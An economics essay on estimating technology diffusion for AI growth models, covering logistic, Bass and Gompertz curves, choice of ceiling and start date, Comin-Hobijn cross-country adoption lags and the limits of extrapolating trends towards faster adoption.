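| Workers using a computer | 1984–2003 | 60% | 0.154 | 1986 | 28 years (25–32) |
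| Workers using a computer | 1984–2003 | 100% | 0.069 | 1998 | 63 years (43–125) |
| Workers using the internet, from Netscape | 1995 and 2005 | 100% | 0.44 | 2005 | 10 years (none) |
| Workers using the internet, from 1983 | 1983 and 2005 | 100% | 0.20 | 2006 | 22 years (none) |

The intervals don't include uncertainty about the ceiling. They also assume that errors in different years are unrelated, which is doubtful for a smooth trend with four or five observations, so they are probably too narrow even if the ceiling is right.

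### The ceiling

Raising the ceiling from 86% to 100% lengthens the spread time of factory motors by 18 years. Part of this increase is direct, because a 78% share is much further from a ceiling of 100% than from one of 86%. With the same four dates, this alone raises the spread time from 26 to 31 years.

The rest comes from step 4. With a ceiling of 100%, the 1899 figure falls just below the 5% cut-off, while the 1939 figure, at 86%, is well inside the range. The fit therefore drops a decade of rapid growth and adds one in which the share hardly changed. Neither change looks like a decision about the spread time, but together they lengthen it to 44 years.

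The ceiling matters even more for computers, because the data cover only the second half of the spread. A ceiling of 60% gives a spread time of 28 years, while a ceiling of 100% gives 63 years. The lower ceiling fits better, because it produces a straighter line (r² of 0.996, compared with 0.93). However, a good fit to a slowing series cannot show whether adoption has stopped permanently or only paused until the next improvement.

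Griliches's own estimates suggest how easily a ceiling can be set too low. In 1957 he estimated ceilings of 60% for Mississippi and 53% for Louisiana. Three years later he reported that hybrid use in the South was still rising and expected it to level off at around 70 to 80%. Better seeds or a better market for corn can raise the ceiling, and presumably the same is true of software.

A fixed ceiling chosen from the data is therefore most convincing when other evidence supports it. For homes, almost everyone eventually got electricity. For factories, decades of later figures show that the share stayed near 85%. There was no comparable evidence for computers at work in 2003, so a modeller should have shown results for several ceilings.

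### Whose adoption

Electricity reached its adoption midpoint about 12 years later in homes than in factories, and its spread through homes took 11 years longer. A model of manufacturing should use the factory series, and a model of consumer spending should use the household series. The factory series also gives a mill with thousands of horsepower far more weight than a small workshop, while the household series counts every dwelling once.

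The national figure for homes also averages over a large gap between urban and farm homes. In 1932 well over 80% of urban homes had electricity, but only 11% of farm homes did. When groups start at different times, the combined curve is flatter than each group's own curve. Suppose two equal-sized groups each have a spread time of ten years, and one starts twenty years after the other. Their combined share takes about 26 years to go from 10% to 90%.

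Griliches found a growth rate of 0.79 for Illinois as a whole in his corn data, but rates above 0.9 in most of its districts and 1.18 in one. A modeller who applies a national growth rate to a single industry will tend to make its adoption too slow, and using one industry's rate for the whole economy will tend to make adoption too fast.

### The start date

The internet's start date could be 1983, when its forerunner, the ARPANET, switched to the protocols the internet still uses. It could also be 12 years later, in 1995, by which time Netscape had made the web easy for ordinary people to browse.

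In an ordinary fit, the choice of starting year doesn't affect the spread time. Counting from 1983 instead of 1995 adds 12 to every year count, but the line keeps its slope. Only the number of years to the midpoint changes. If adoption reached half its ceiling in 2003, the midpoint is 20 years after 1983 or 8 years after 1995.

With the shortcut, the start date does change the slope, because it is one of the two points that determine the curve. The share rises from 1% to 45% in ten years if the curve starts with Netscape, and in 22 years if it starts in 1983. Moving the start date back to 1983 therefore more than doubles the spread time, from 10 years to 22.

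Neither curve seems to fit very well. In October 2003 about 40% of workers used the internet at work, according to the Current Population Survey. The Netscape curve gives 25% for that date. The 1983 curve gives 35%, which is closer, but it also has 10% of workers using the internet at work by 1995, which is probably too many. Actual use seems to have risen quickly and then flattened, consistent with Arnon's observation that adoption at work slows sharply after the first decade.

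Arnon dates computer adoption from the IBM PC of 1981, but the survey asks about computers of any kind, and many offices already had terminals connected to a mainframe. With a ceiling of 60%, the fitted curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling in about 1972, nine years before the IBM PC. A modeller who paired this series with a 1981 start date and assumed that almost nobody used a computer at work before then would make computer adoption look much faster than it was.

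### When a logistic curve is the wrong shape

All the series above are shares. For measures of total use, such as kilowatt-hours per person, Comin and colleagues found that the logistic curve is often the wrong shape.

Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, describe a test of this kind on 5,678 technology-country pairs. They excluded pairs whose data covered only the late stages of the spread and pairs where a newer technology had replaced the old one. The logistic curve did badly in 53% of the remaining 3,921. The most common problem, in 1,098 cases, was a ceiling that kept rising. In another 454, the fitted curve sloped downward even though nothing had replaced the technology. In Tanzania, for instance, cars per person fell because the population grew faster than the number of cars. Some curves implied that a country had adopted a technology before it was invented.

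The reason is easy to see if we split total use U into the share of people who use a technology, A, and the average use per user, u. Comin and Mestieri give the example of credit cards, where the number of transactions per person is the fraction of people with a card multiplied by the number of transactions per cardholder. If A follows a logistic curve and u grows at a steady rate g, then

$$U = A \times u, \qquad \text{growth rate of } U = k\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right) + g$$

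As adoption approaches its ceiling, the first term goes to zero and total use keeps growing at the rate g, without leveling off. If someone fits a logistic curve to total use anyway, the estimated ceiling will rise as new data come in.

By 1950, for example, 94% of American homes had electric light, which left little room for growth on the extensive margin. But according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*, residential electricity consumption rose from 72 billion kilowatt-hours in 1950 to 196 billion in 1960 and 453 billion in 1970, a sixfold increase in twenty years, while the population grew by only about a third. Consumption in 1950 was therefore only 16% of its 1970 level, even though adoption measured by homes connected was nearly complete.

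Comin and Mestieri use a different curve for this kind of data, one that rises steeply at first on a logarithmic scale and then settles into a straight upward trend with no ceiling. This lets them compare countries by how far the curve is shifted to the right (later arrival) or downward (less intensive use).

A logistic curve can still fit data that include some of the intensive margin, as long as the measure has an upper limit. For example, Griliches's share of acreage planted with hybrid corn depends on how many farmers used hybrids and on how much of their land they planted with them. Almost no farmers in Iowa planted all their land with hybrids the first time, but a logistic curve still fitted the data well because the share could not go above 100%. The share of factory horsepower has the same kind of limit.

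A modeller can therefore reasonably use a logistic curve for the share of workers who use AI, or the share of tasks that people do with it, if there is some evidence about the ceiling. There is no similar reason to expect a logistic curve for the number of queries or the computing power that AI uses. A growth model that needs total use should have a separate equation for use per user, so that output can keep rising after the number of users stops growing.

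Even for shares, the logistic curve describes adoption but doesn't explain it. Griliches later observed that time in the logistic is "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rises just because years go by. He dealt with this by fitting many areas separately and then explaining why their parameters differed. A modeller with one national series for electricity and one for computers can't do the same.

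### Bass and Gompertz curves

Two other S-curves are common. The Bass model, from research on marketing, distinguishes between people who adopt on their own initiative and people who copy existing users:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(p + q\frac{A}{K}\right)(K - A)$$

In the Bass curve, the innovation coefficient p sets how many people adopt without influence from others, and the imitation coefficient q sets how strongly existing users attract new ones. If p is zero, the Bass curve is the logistic curve with k equal to q. If p is positive, adoption can start from zero at launch, so the curve has a true start date.

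*Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* plots curves for several values of p, the innovation coefficient, and q, the imitation coefficient. With q at 0.4 and p at 0.03, adoption reaches 10% of its ceiling 2.2 years after launch and has a spread time of 9.1 years. Lowering p to 0.005 delays the 10% mark to 5.7 years but lengthens the spread time only to 10.6 years. The innovation coefficient therefore mostly determines how long early adoption takes, and the imitation coefficient has more influence on later adoption.

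The extra parameter makes the model harder to estimate early on. The textbook chapter *Product Adoption and Diffusion* notes that stable estimates require data up to the peak in sales, by which time a forecast is much less useful. The basic version also omits repeat purchases and successive product generations, both of which matter for AI systems that developers replace every few months.

The Gompertz curve is lopsided:

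$$A(t) = K\exp\left(-e^{-g(t - m)}\right)$$

Here g is a growth parameter, and m is the date of fastest growth, when adoption is at about 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic curve. The spread time is 3.08/g. Adoption approaches the ceiling slowly, so this curve suits technologies whose last adopters take an especially long time.

For factory motors, changing the ceiling moves the estimated spread time by more than a decade with either curve, while switching between the logistic and Gompertz curves moves it by a few years at most. With a ceiling of 86% and the same four dates, the spread time is 26 years with the logistic and 27 with the Gompertz. With a ceiling of 100% and the dates from 1909 to 1939, it is 44 years with the logistic and 40 with the Gompertz.

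A modeller can also measure the speed of adoption without choosing a curve. Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki (1989), in *The Diffusion of Innovations*, argue that imposing a particular curve can seriously bias the estimates and make technologies hard to compare. They propose using the average gap between the adoption dates of two randomly chosen adopters, and apply the measure to hospital CT scanners. The gap has the same meaning whatever the shape of the curve, and if adoption is logistic it equals 2/k, or about 12 years for factory motors with the 86% ceiling. But calculating it requires knowing or assuming when the late adopters adopted, so the problem of the ceiling remains for a young technology.

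## What cross-country estimates of adoption lags measure

The best-known estimate of how long new technologies take to reach a country is 45 years. It comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which Comin and Hobijn study 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. (Their 2008 draft put the average at 47.) Using this number directly would be a mistake in most growth models, because it averages over rich and poor countries and measures only the time until a technology arrives, which can be decades before most people use it. The arrival dates are also estimates that depend on a model.

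### Why the arrival date needs a model

The data come from the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset. According to *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009), it covers 104 technologies in 161 countries up to 2003. Some entries measure machines in use, such as the tonnage of ships. Others measure output, such as tons of steel from a particular kind of furnace, or the number of users, such as households with cable television.

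Few of the entries are shares of potential adopters, like Griliches's share of corn acreage. Calculating such a share requires deciding who the potential adopters are and surveying them, which researchers have done for only a few technologies in a few countries. National totals are much easier to find, though they combine the extensive and intensive margins.

Many of the series also begin long after the technology reached the country, so Comin and Hobijn can't look up the year of first use. They instead estimate an arrival date from how use grew later.

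### How the bend in a curve gives a date

In Comin and Hobijn's model, a technology is a series of versions, each more productive than the last. The first tractor is one version, and every improved tractor is another. New versions appear all the time, but a country can use one only after a firm pays a fixed cost to introduce it there.

The firm introduces a version when the expected profits cover the cost. This cost is higher when the version is close to the world frontier, so firms wait until it has aged a little. The wait is called the adoption lag. It depends on the country's barriers to adoption and, in the long run, is the same for every version. A country with a 20-year lag gets the first tractor, and every later model, 20 years late.

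Once a technology has arrived, its productivity grows for two reasons. New versions are better than old ones, which adds growth at a steady rate. Having more versions to choose from also raises productivity, just as a haulage firm does better with several sizes of lorry than with one. This gain from variety is large at first, because a second version doubles the choice, but the fiftieth adds very little. Use of the technology therefore grows quickly after arrival and then more slowly, so the curve of its use over time bends.

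The equation that Comin and Hobijn estimate is, with the error term left out,

$$\ln U = a + \ln Y + bt + \beta\left[0.3\ln(t - T) - 0.7\ln\frac{Y}{N}\right]$$

Here U is total use of the technology, Y is the country's GDP, N is its population and T is the arrival date. The equation includes ln Y because larger economies buy more of everything, and the last term because wages, and so production costs, are higher in richer countries. The constant a captures how heavily a country uses the technology. The steady trend b and the coefficient β are the same for all countries. The value 0.3 is calibrated from estimates of firms' price markups, and 0.7 from the share of American income that goes to workers.

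The arrival date appears only in ln(t − T). Because the slope of 0.3 ln(t − T) is 0.3/(t − T), the gain from variety adds 0.3β/(t − T) to the annual growth of use. In a follow-up study, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) report an average estimate that makes 0.3β about 1.07 for technologies counted in machines. At that value, the gain from variety adds about 10.7 percentage points a year to the growth from trend and income ten years after arrival, 5.4 points after 20 years, 2.1 after 50 years and 1.1 after 100 years.

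We can also work backwards from the growth rate to the arrival date. If the number of machines in a country is growing 5.4% a year faster than trend and income explain, the technology arrived about 20 years ago. Whether the country has many machines or few doesn't change this estimate, because that affects only the constant a.

Comin and Hobijn first estimate b and β by fitting the equation to American data, which they consider the most reliable. They then use those values for every other country, estimating only a and T for each.

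Their main example is steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to 1788, the year of the first American patent for a steamboat design.

| Country | Estimated arrival | Adoption lag | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1813 | 25 years | 0.95 |
| Argentina | 1868 | 80 years | 0.96 |
| Japan | 1901 | 113 years | 0.14 |
| Nigeria | 1959 | 171 years | 0.85 |

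The American curve is fairly flat in the early data, so the estimated arrival is early. Argentina's curve is steeper in most years, and Japan's is steeper still. But Japan's curve ends up higher than Argentina's, and in the equation, heavier use accounts for this. The fit for Japan is poor because the Second World War destroyed nearly all of its merchant fleet, which the model cannot represent.

None of these dates comes from a record of a first voyage. The American date is 1813, but the data begin in 1820.

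### How reliable the estimates are

In the 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn had more than ten annual observations for 1,278 country-technology pairs. They discarded 397 estimates as implausible because they put the technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, and another 45 as too imprecise. That left 836 estimates, or 65% of the pairs.

They give three reasons for the implausible dates. Some series are too noisy to show a bend. In others the curve bends the wrong way, as in some African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war. And some series start so late that the curve is almost straight. By the formula above, the extra growth falls by 1.8 percentage points between 10 and 12 years after arrival, which is easy to see in data, but by less than 0.2 points between 100 and 120 years after arrival. So when a series starts late, a small error in measured growth can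 move the estimated arrival date by decades.

The discarded estimates are almost all for older technologies. Comin and Hobijn kept 213 of 216 estimates for personal computers, mobile phones and the internet, but only 67 of 142 for telephones and 29 of 94 for air freight. This lowers the average lag, because newer technologies have much shorter lags. The average is 47 years overall, about 12 for personal computers, mobile phones, the internet and MRI scanners, and about 60 for the rest. Comin and Hobijn also suspect that they underestimate the lags of poor countries, where the older and slower technologies are more often missing.

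To check the method, they generated artificial data from their own model and recovered the true lags to within about two weeks on average. This shows only that the estimation works if the model is right. Comin and Mestieri ran a more informative test, of whether the curves bend the same way everywhere. They let β differ between countries and could not reject a common value in 94% of cases. The resulting lags had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the originals across the whole sample, but only 0.78 within a typical technology, so the ranking of countries for any one technology is less certain than the differences between technologies.

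The model also assumes that each country's lag for a given technology never changes. If a country catches up later, the estimate still mostly reflects the lag when the technology arrived.

### Technology matters more than country

The lags vary widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years, nearly as large as the mean. The median is only 35 years. Comin and Hobijn attribute 54% of the variance to differences between technologies and 18% to differences between countries. Another 11% comes from the overlap between the two, since the sample doesn't cover the same technologies in every country, and 17% remains unexplained.

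The choice of comparison technology therefore matters more than the choice of country when setting an adoption lag for AI. The average lag is 118 years for ships and 8 for the internet, and newer inventions generally have shorter lags, so an average over inventions from 1788 to 1983 depends mostly on which inventions it includes.

### Adding intensity of use

A technology can arrive in a country and then remain rare. Comin and Mestieri (2018) therefore estimate both the adoption lag and the intensity of use, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They estimate the lag from the bend, as before, and the intensity from the constant a, after correcting for late arrival. They express intensity relative to the average of 17 Western countries, a group that includes Japan.

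The mean adoption lag is 42 years. It is 47 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. The average country uses a technology at 47% of the Western level, but the figure is 27% for cars, 55% for personal computers and 83% for cotton spindles.

Adoption lags and intensity of use have very different effects on income. Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of both into a growth model and simulated 1820 to 2000. The income gap between Western countries and the rest of the world grew by a factor of 3.9 over that period, and by a factor of about 2.9 in the simulation. When they kept the differences in intensity at their pre-industrial level and changed only the lags, the gap in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, but in the twentieth century incomes still diverged even though technologies were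 reaching poor countries much sooner. A world model that includes arrival lags but leaves out intensity would therefore predict that poor countries catch up far more than they did.

The simulation also shows that a faster technological frontier raises growth slowly. The frontier speeds up in 1765, but growth in Western countries doesn't start to rise until about 1830 and reaches its new rate of 2% only by 1900. Part of this delay is the adoption lag, and part is the time new technologies take to become a large share of output.

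### The 2026 extension

Fink and colleagues at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, repeated the exercise with 31 technologies, adding electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network. They found a mean lag of 41 years.

| Study | Technologies | Estimates kept | Mean lag | Electricity | Personal computers | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
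| Comin and Hobijn, 2008 draft | 15 | 65% | 47 | 57 | 14 | 8 |
| Comin and Mestieri, 2013 | 25 | 67% | 44 | 48 | 16 | 7 |
| Comin and Mestieri, 2017 | 25 | 65% | 42 | 47 | 14 | 6 |
| Fink and colleagues, 2026 | 31 | 57% | 41 | 49 | 14 | 6 |

The four studies use largely the same data and nearly the same equation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Even so, the estimate for electricity fell by about ten years after the 2008 draft, when the method changed. Both of Comin and Mestieri's studies estimate the common parameters from three countries instead of one and keep a different set of countries, and the 2017 and 2026 studies also add controls for each decade. A margin of error of ten years either way therefore seems reasonable for an older technology, before allowing for any error in the model itself.

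A more basic problem with some of the new estimates is that the equation contains the logarithm of t − T, so it can't place an arrival later than the start of the data. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, and their data on electric cars begin in 2010. Their average lag is 37 years, which puts the arrival in 2010, and the standard deviation across 21 countries is only one year. The median lags for second- and fourth-generation mobile networks also put arrival in the first year of data, 2000 and 2012 respectively. These figures probably reflect when the records begin more than when the technology arrived, so the two-year average lag for 4G is weak evidence that technologies now spread almost instantly.

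Fink and colleagues put developing economies' intensity of use at 53% of the level in advanced economies. The figure for 4G is 135%, but it is based on the number of people who live within reach of a 4G network, whether or not they own a phone. The figures for personal computers and the internet are 50% and 44%. These two are closer to the measure needed for a model of AI use, since they are based on the number of machines and users.

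Technology again explains more of the variance in lags than country does (44% against 14%), but the unexplained part has grown to 28%.

### What goes wrong when 45 years goes into a model

Suppose AI would add one percentage point a year to growth in the American economy. If a modeller uses a fixed delay of 45 years, output settles 36% below its potential. With a delay of five years, Comin and Hobijn's estimate for the internet in the United States, the shortfall is 5%.

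Lags in leading economies are much shorter than the average. The 2008 draft lists how far each group of countries differs from the mean for each technology, and adding those differences back gives approximate lags in years:

| Technology | Invention date used | All countries | United States | Other OECD countries | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 | 32 | 69 |
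| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 | 33 | 48 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD column leaves out Britain and Japan, which the draft lists separately. With all 15 technologies weighted equally, the average lag is about 46 years for all countries, 32 for the other OECD countries and 21 for the United States.

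Even for the United States, the model estimates the date from which the growth in use best fits its curve, rather than the date of first use. For electricity, counting from Pearl Street to first use gives a lag of zero, but the estimate is 20 years, which puts arrival at about 1902. Factory motors reached 10% of their ceiling at about that time on the logistic curve fitted earlier, so in this case the estimated arrival falls close to the start of the spread time. For passenger railways, the estimated arrival can be far from first use. The invention date is 1825, when the first regular service to carry both goods and passengers opened in England, but the estimated British lag is 106 years, which would mean that passenger trains arrived in Britain in 1931. Comin and Hobijn say that passenger railways are one of the technologies their equation fits worst, because it applies the American trend,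 including the later decline of rail travel, to every other country.

The lag also depends on what counts as the invention. For personal computers, the invention is the first computer built around a microprocessor, in 1973. An eight-year American lag then puts their arrival in the United States in 1981, the year of the IBM PC and the year Arnon starts counting from. A modeller who takes the lag from this table and the start date from Arnon would count those eight years twice.

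Using 45 years as a spread time is a different mistake, because an adoption lag has ended by the time the technology begins to spread within a country. A logistic curve with a spread time of 45 years has a growth rate k of 0.098, compared with 0.169 for electric motors in American factories. The cross-country data don't support the slower rate, because the equation has no ceiling and doesn't measure the share of people or firms that use a technology.

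### Years behind the United States

A simpler measure, the usage lag, does not require the model. It is the number of years since the United States last used a technology as heavily, per person, as a given country does now. In Comin and Mestieri's example, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States did in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. Spain's usage lag for personal computers in 2002 was 13 years.

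In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) calculate these figures for ten technologies in up to 185 countries. In 1970, 32 of 112 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, when Ford sold its first Model T. Countries that were far behind in one technology were usually far behind in the others and in income.

The method needs a long series only for the United States, but even that series can be too short. If a country's use is lower than any level in the American records, the data give only a minimum for its lag. The United States also sometimes lags other countries, as in 2000, when 28 of 145 countries, including most of Western Europe, had more mobile phones per person.

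A usage lag also combines late arrival with low intensity. Suppose a country uses half as much electricity per person as the United States, and American use has been growing at a rate g. The country's usage lag is ln 2/g years, which is 8 years if American use grew by 9% a year and 35 years if it grew by 2%, although the gap in use is the same. If a model treats the 35 years as a delay, the country will reach today's American level in 35 years, but it may never reach that level if low intensity causes the gap.

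### Which number to use

A model of the United States alone can set the adoption lag to zero for a technology that American companies invent and sell at home, and take the spread time from American data. If the model allows only one fixed delay, that delay must also account for the spread. A reasonable value is the time from the start date to the midpoint of the spread, which for electricity in factories is 33 years, from 1882 to 1915.

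A model of rich countries requires an estimate of how far the others are behind the leader, which is the difference between their adoption lags and the leader's. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the other OECD countries were about 12 years behind the United States in electricity, 5 years in personal computers and 1 year in the internet. The gap in arrival may be even smaller for generative AI. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced more than 70% of global traffic to generative AI tools at launch, but about 25% a month later.

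A world model should give each country or region its own lag and then add up the countries' or regions' output. The published averages weight every country equally, so Burundi's lag counts as much as Germany's. Suppose the world consisted of 40 poor countries with a lag of 60 years and 10 rich ones with a lag of 20. The simple average would be 52 years, but if the rich countries produced 60% of world output, the average weighted by output would be 36.

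The world model also needs a parameter for how intensively a country uses AI after it arrives. If AI follows the pattern of personal computers and the internet, a developing country would use it about half as intensively as an advanced one, and modellers have no good reason to assume that this gap will close by itself.

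## Extrapolating the trend towards faster adoption

Newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention than older ones did. Steamships took more than a century to reach the average country and the internet took less than a decade, so a modeller might expect AI to be faster still. How much faster depends mostly on the shape of the trend line. For a technology invented in 2022, economists' fitted lines imply adoption lags of minus seven years, about a year and a half, eight years, and ten years.

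### Three versions of the trend

Comin and Hobijn describe a linear trend in which the average adoption lag shrinks by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The slope is almost the same before and after 1950, so the speed-up began long before computers or post-war globalisation. They add that the trend "cannot go on forever".

Comin and Mestieri fit a percentage decline instead, which can never take the lag below zero:

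$$\ln D = a - b\,(v - 1820)$$

Here D is the adoption lag in years and v is the year of invention. For Western countries b is 0.0076, so the lag shrinks by about 0.76% with each later year of invention and halves every 91 years. For the rest of the world the rate is 1.06%, because poorer countries started with much longer lags and have been catching up.

Fink and colleagues run the same regression on their 31 technologies and find that lags shrink at a rate of 0.68% in advanced economies and 1.22% in developing ones. When they split the sample at 1990, the worldwide rate is 0.92% for technologies invented before that year and 5.7% for those invented after it. Lags therefore shrink about six times faster for the newer technologies. Fink and colleagues describe this as adopting newer technologies about six times faster, which is a different claim.

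Even that jump may come from measuring the decline in percentages rather than from a real acceleration. On Comin and Hobijn's line, the lag falls by a steady 0.43 years for each year later that a technology was invented. That is a fall of 0.9% a year when the lag is 46 years and 5.4% a year when it is 8.

### The lag for a technology invented in 2022

Comin and Mestieri's Western equation has a = 3.60, and 2022 is 202 years after 1820, so

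$$\ln D = 3.60 - 0.0076 \times 202 = 2.065, \qquad D = e^{2.065} \approx 7.9 \text{ years}$$

The table repeats this for the other equations, and for an invention date of 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The straight line here passes through the average of Comin and Hobijn's 15 technologies, a lag of 46 years for an invention date of 1898.

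| Trend | Years for the lag to halve | Lag if invented in 2017 | Lag if invented in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Mestieri, Western countries | 91 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Fink and colleagues, advanced economies | 102 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| Fink and colleagues, advanced economies, pre-1990 technologies | 122 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Fink and colleagues, developing economies | 57 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Fink and colleagues, world, post-1990 technologies | 12 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
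| Comin and Hobijn, straight line | – | −5 | −7 |

The straight line reaches a lag of zero in about 2005. After that it implies that countries adopt technologies before anyone invents them, so it is no use for estimating AI's adoption lag.

The long-run percentage trends are much safer to extend because they are now nearly flat. In their simulation of world incomes, Comin and Mestieri hold lags constant after 1983, when their newest technology, the internet, was invented. Their equation gives a Western lag of 10.6 years for a technology invented that year, and extending it by another 39 years, to 2022, shortens the lag by less than three years.

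The estimate is also fairly stable across methods. Comin and Mestieri's 2013 draft has slightly different coefficients and gives a lag of 7.6 years for a 2022 invention. The later version re-estimates the Western slope in six other ways and gets rates between 0.59% and 0.84%. If the average lag in the data stays the same, those slopes imply lags of 7 to 10 years.

The lag for a single technology can still be far from the trend line. The year of invention explains only 27% of the variation in Western lags (measured in logs), and 20% in Fink and colleagues' advanced economies. For the internet, the Western equation gives a lag of 10.6 years, while Comin and Hobijn's estimate for OECD countries other than the United States, Britain and Japan is 6 years.

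Extending the equations for each country group separately also gives implausible results. Fink and colleagues' lines for advanced and developing economies cross at about 1980, after which they imply that developing countries adopt first, by two years for a 2022 invention. This is probably a result of fitting one constant rate of catch-up to two centuries of data.

On the long-run trends, dating the invention to 2017 instead of 2022 lengthens the lag by only about four months but makes the arrival date almost five years earlier. With the Western equation, the arrival date is 2025 for an invention date of 2017 and 2030 for 2022. The choice of invention date matters more here than the choice between the two studies' long-run trends.

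### Slow adopters that the data leave out

Estimated lags for recent technologies can only be short, because the data end soon after the technologies were invented. Comin and Hobijn's data stop in 2003, and they estimate a lag only for countries with more than ten years of figures. A country's internet figures therefore had to begin by about 1993, ten years after the invention date, so a country that first went online in 1998 is left out. Since the method can't place an arrival later than the first year of data, no country could have an internet lag much above ten years. The 90th and 99th percentiles of the estimates are both 11 years.

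This truncation can produce a downward trend by itself. Suppose lags never change and, for every technology, are evenly spread between 0 and 40 years, averaging 20. Data up to 2003 capture the whole range for an invention of 1882, but only lags of up to ten years for an invention of 1983, and these average 5. Someone comparing the two averages would wrongly conclude that adoption had become four times faster.

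Comin and Mestieri's six alternative estimates allow for differences in the shape of the curve, in how demand rises with income and in the obsolescence of old technologies, but none corrects for countries that had not yet adopted when the data ended. Fink and colleagues have figures up to 2023 for the technologies they added, but the 99th percentile of their internet lags is still only 10 years.

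Truncation mainly affects the trend for poor countries. Comin and Hobijn have electricity estimates for 24 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa but internet estimates for only three. For OECD countries other than the United States, Britain and Japan, they have 15 electricity estimates and 19 internet estimates, and the average internet lag of 6 years is well below the limit. The Western trend is therefore more trustworthy than the world trend, even for modelling the whole world.

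Discarding implausibly early arrival dates, most of them for older technologies, causes a second bias. Errors that make a lag too long are harder to recognise, so they stay in the data. This imbalance raises the average lag of older technologies and makes the decline since then look steeper.

### Three generations of mobile network

The trend that gives 1.6 years is based on the second, third and fourth generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G). Fink and colleagues have 90 country estimates for them but only three invention dates, so the line effectively runs through three points, with average lags of 8, 7 and 2 years. They discarded another 153 estimates, including 87 of the 110 for 2G. That left 12 observations for advanced economies, and the slope for those economies is not significantly different from zero at the usual 5% level. They advise caution about that result.

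A bigger problem is that these lags may only reflect when the records start, which is 9, 6 and 3 years after the dates of invention. A line fitted to those three gaps falls by 6.0% a year, close to the 5.7% for the estimated lags. The steep trend could therefore mean only that statisticians began counting sooner after each successive invention.

The invention dates of newer technologies aren't comparable with those of older ones either. Fink and colleagues date 3G from its public launch in Japan and 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, but they date the mobile phone from 1973, the year of the first call from a portable phone. Counting from a launch leaves out the years of development between prototype and product. 4G was also an upgrade for phone companies that already had masts, customers and shops. In Comin and Hobijn's model, it would be a new version of an existing technology.

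Fink and colleagues' abstract gives yet another figure, an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000. The source of this figure is unclear, because the only such technologies in their table are 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years. The average for everything invented since 1950 is about 17 years, so the 15-year figure may cover a longer period than the abstract states.

### Solar power and electric cars

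Adoption of some recent technologies has been slower than the trend implies. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 56 years for solar power, which they date from the first silicon solar cell in 1954. Their own worldwide trend gives 18 years for a technology from that year. The lag for wind power was 23 years, against 13 on the trend. The lag for electric cars, 37 years, is also far above the trend's 14, but that may only be because the records start late. That doesn't explain the lag for solar power, whose records go back to 1983.

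Personal computers and mobile phones, which have the same invention date as electric cars (1973), have an average lag of 14 years. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, ease of scaling up and government policy may explain the differences among green technologies. A late invention date doesn't guarantee a short lag, and a modeller who applies the trend to AI assumes that AI resembles the computer more than the solar panel.

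### Faster arrival and faster spread

These regressions all concern the time until a technology arrives. They don't show whether technologies have also come to spread faster after they arrive, because in Comin and Mestieri's model a change in the lag shifts the usage curve in time without changing its shape.

Comin and colleagues find that, for a typical technology, differences in use between countries shrink by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in 17 years. The gap has closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But this measures how quickly countries' levels of use converge, which can happen even while use is rising slowly in all of them.

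The best evidence that spread itself has sped up comes from household goods. Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, fits logistic curves to 31 electrical appliances and other durables in American homes between 1923 and 1996. The estimated spread time was 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 and 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. If the spread time kept halving every 34 years, it would be about 3 years for a product that reached 5% in 2022.

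There are good reasons not to use that number for AI at work. Van den Bulte finds that rising purchasing power, demographic change and the kinds of product in the sample account for nearly all of the acceleration, and that no trend remains after controlling for them. Curves for the newest products also have to be fitted before adoption is complete, and underestimating the final level of adoption makes the spread look too fast. Finally, a firm may have to redesign its work around AI, whereas a household doesn't have to do so for a video recorder.

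Workplace technologies show little sign of a trend towards faster adoption. Computers took about as long to spread through American workplaces (28 years, with a ceiling of 60%) as electric motors took to spread through factories some seven decades earlier (26 years), and hybrid corn spread through Iowa faster than either. Three technologies are too few to rule out a trend, but they don't justify assuming one in a model.

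Job advertisements suggest that even recent digital technologies spread slowly within a country. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, searched patents for phrases that were new since 1970 and used them to identify 1,286 technologies, including cloud computing and machine learning. They found 51 million American job advertisements from the 2010s that mention at least one of these technologies. Hiring starts concentrated in a few cities. Over the first ten years after a technology takes off in patents, their measure of geographic concentration falls by 18.5%, and at that pace hiring would take more than 50 years to spread evenly across the country.

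The jobs also open up slowly to less educated workers. When a technology emerges, 57% of the job postings that mention it require a college degree, and 30 years later about 50% still do. Much of the geographic spread comes from lower-skilled jobs that involve using the technology, while research, development and production stay near the places that pioneered it.

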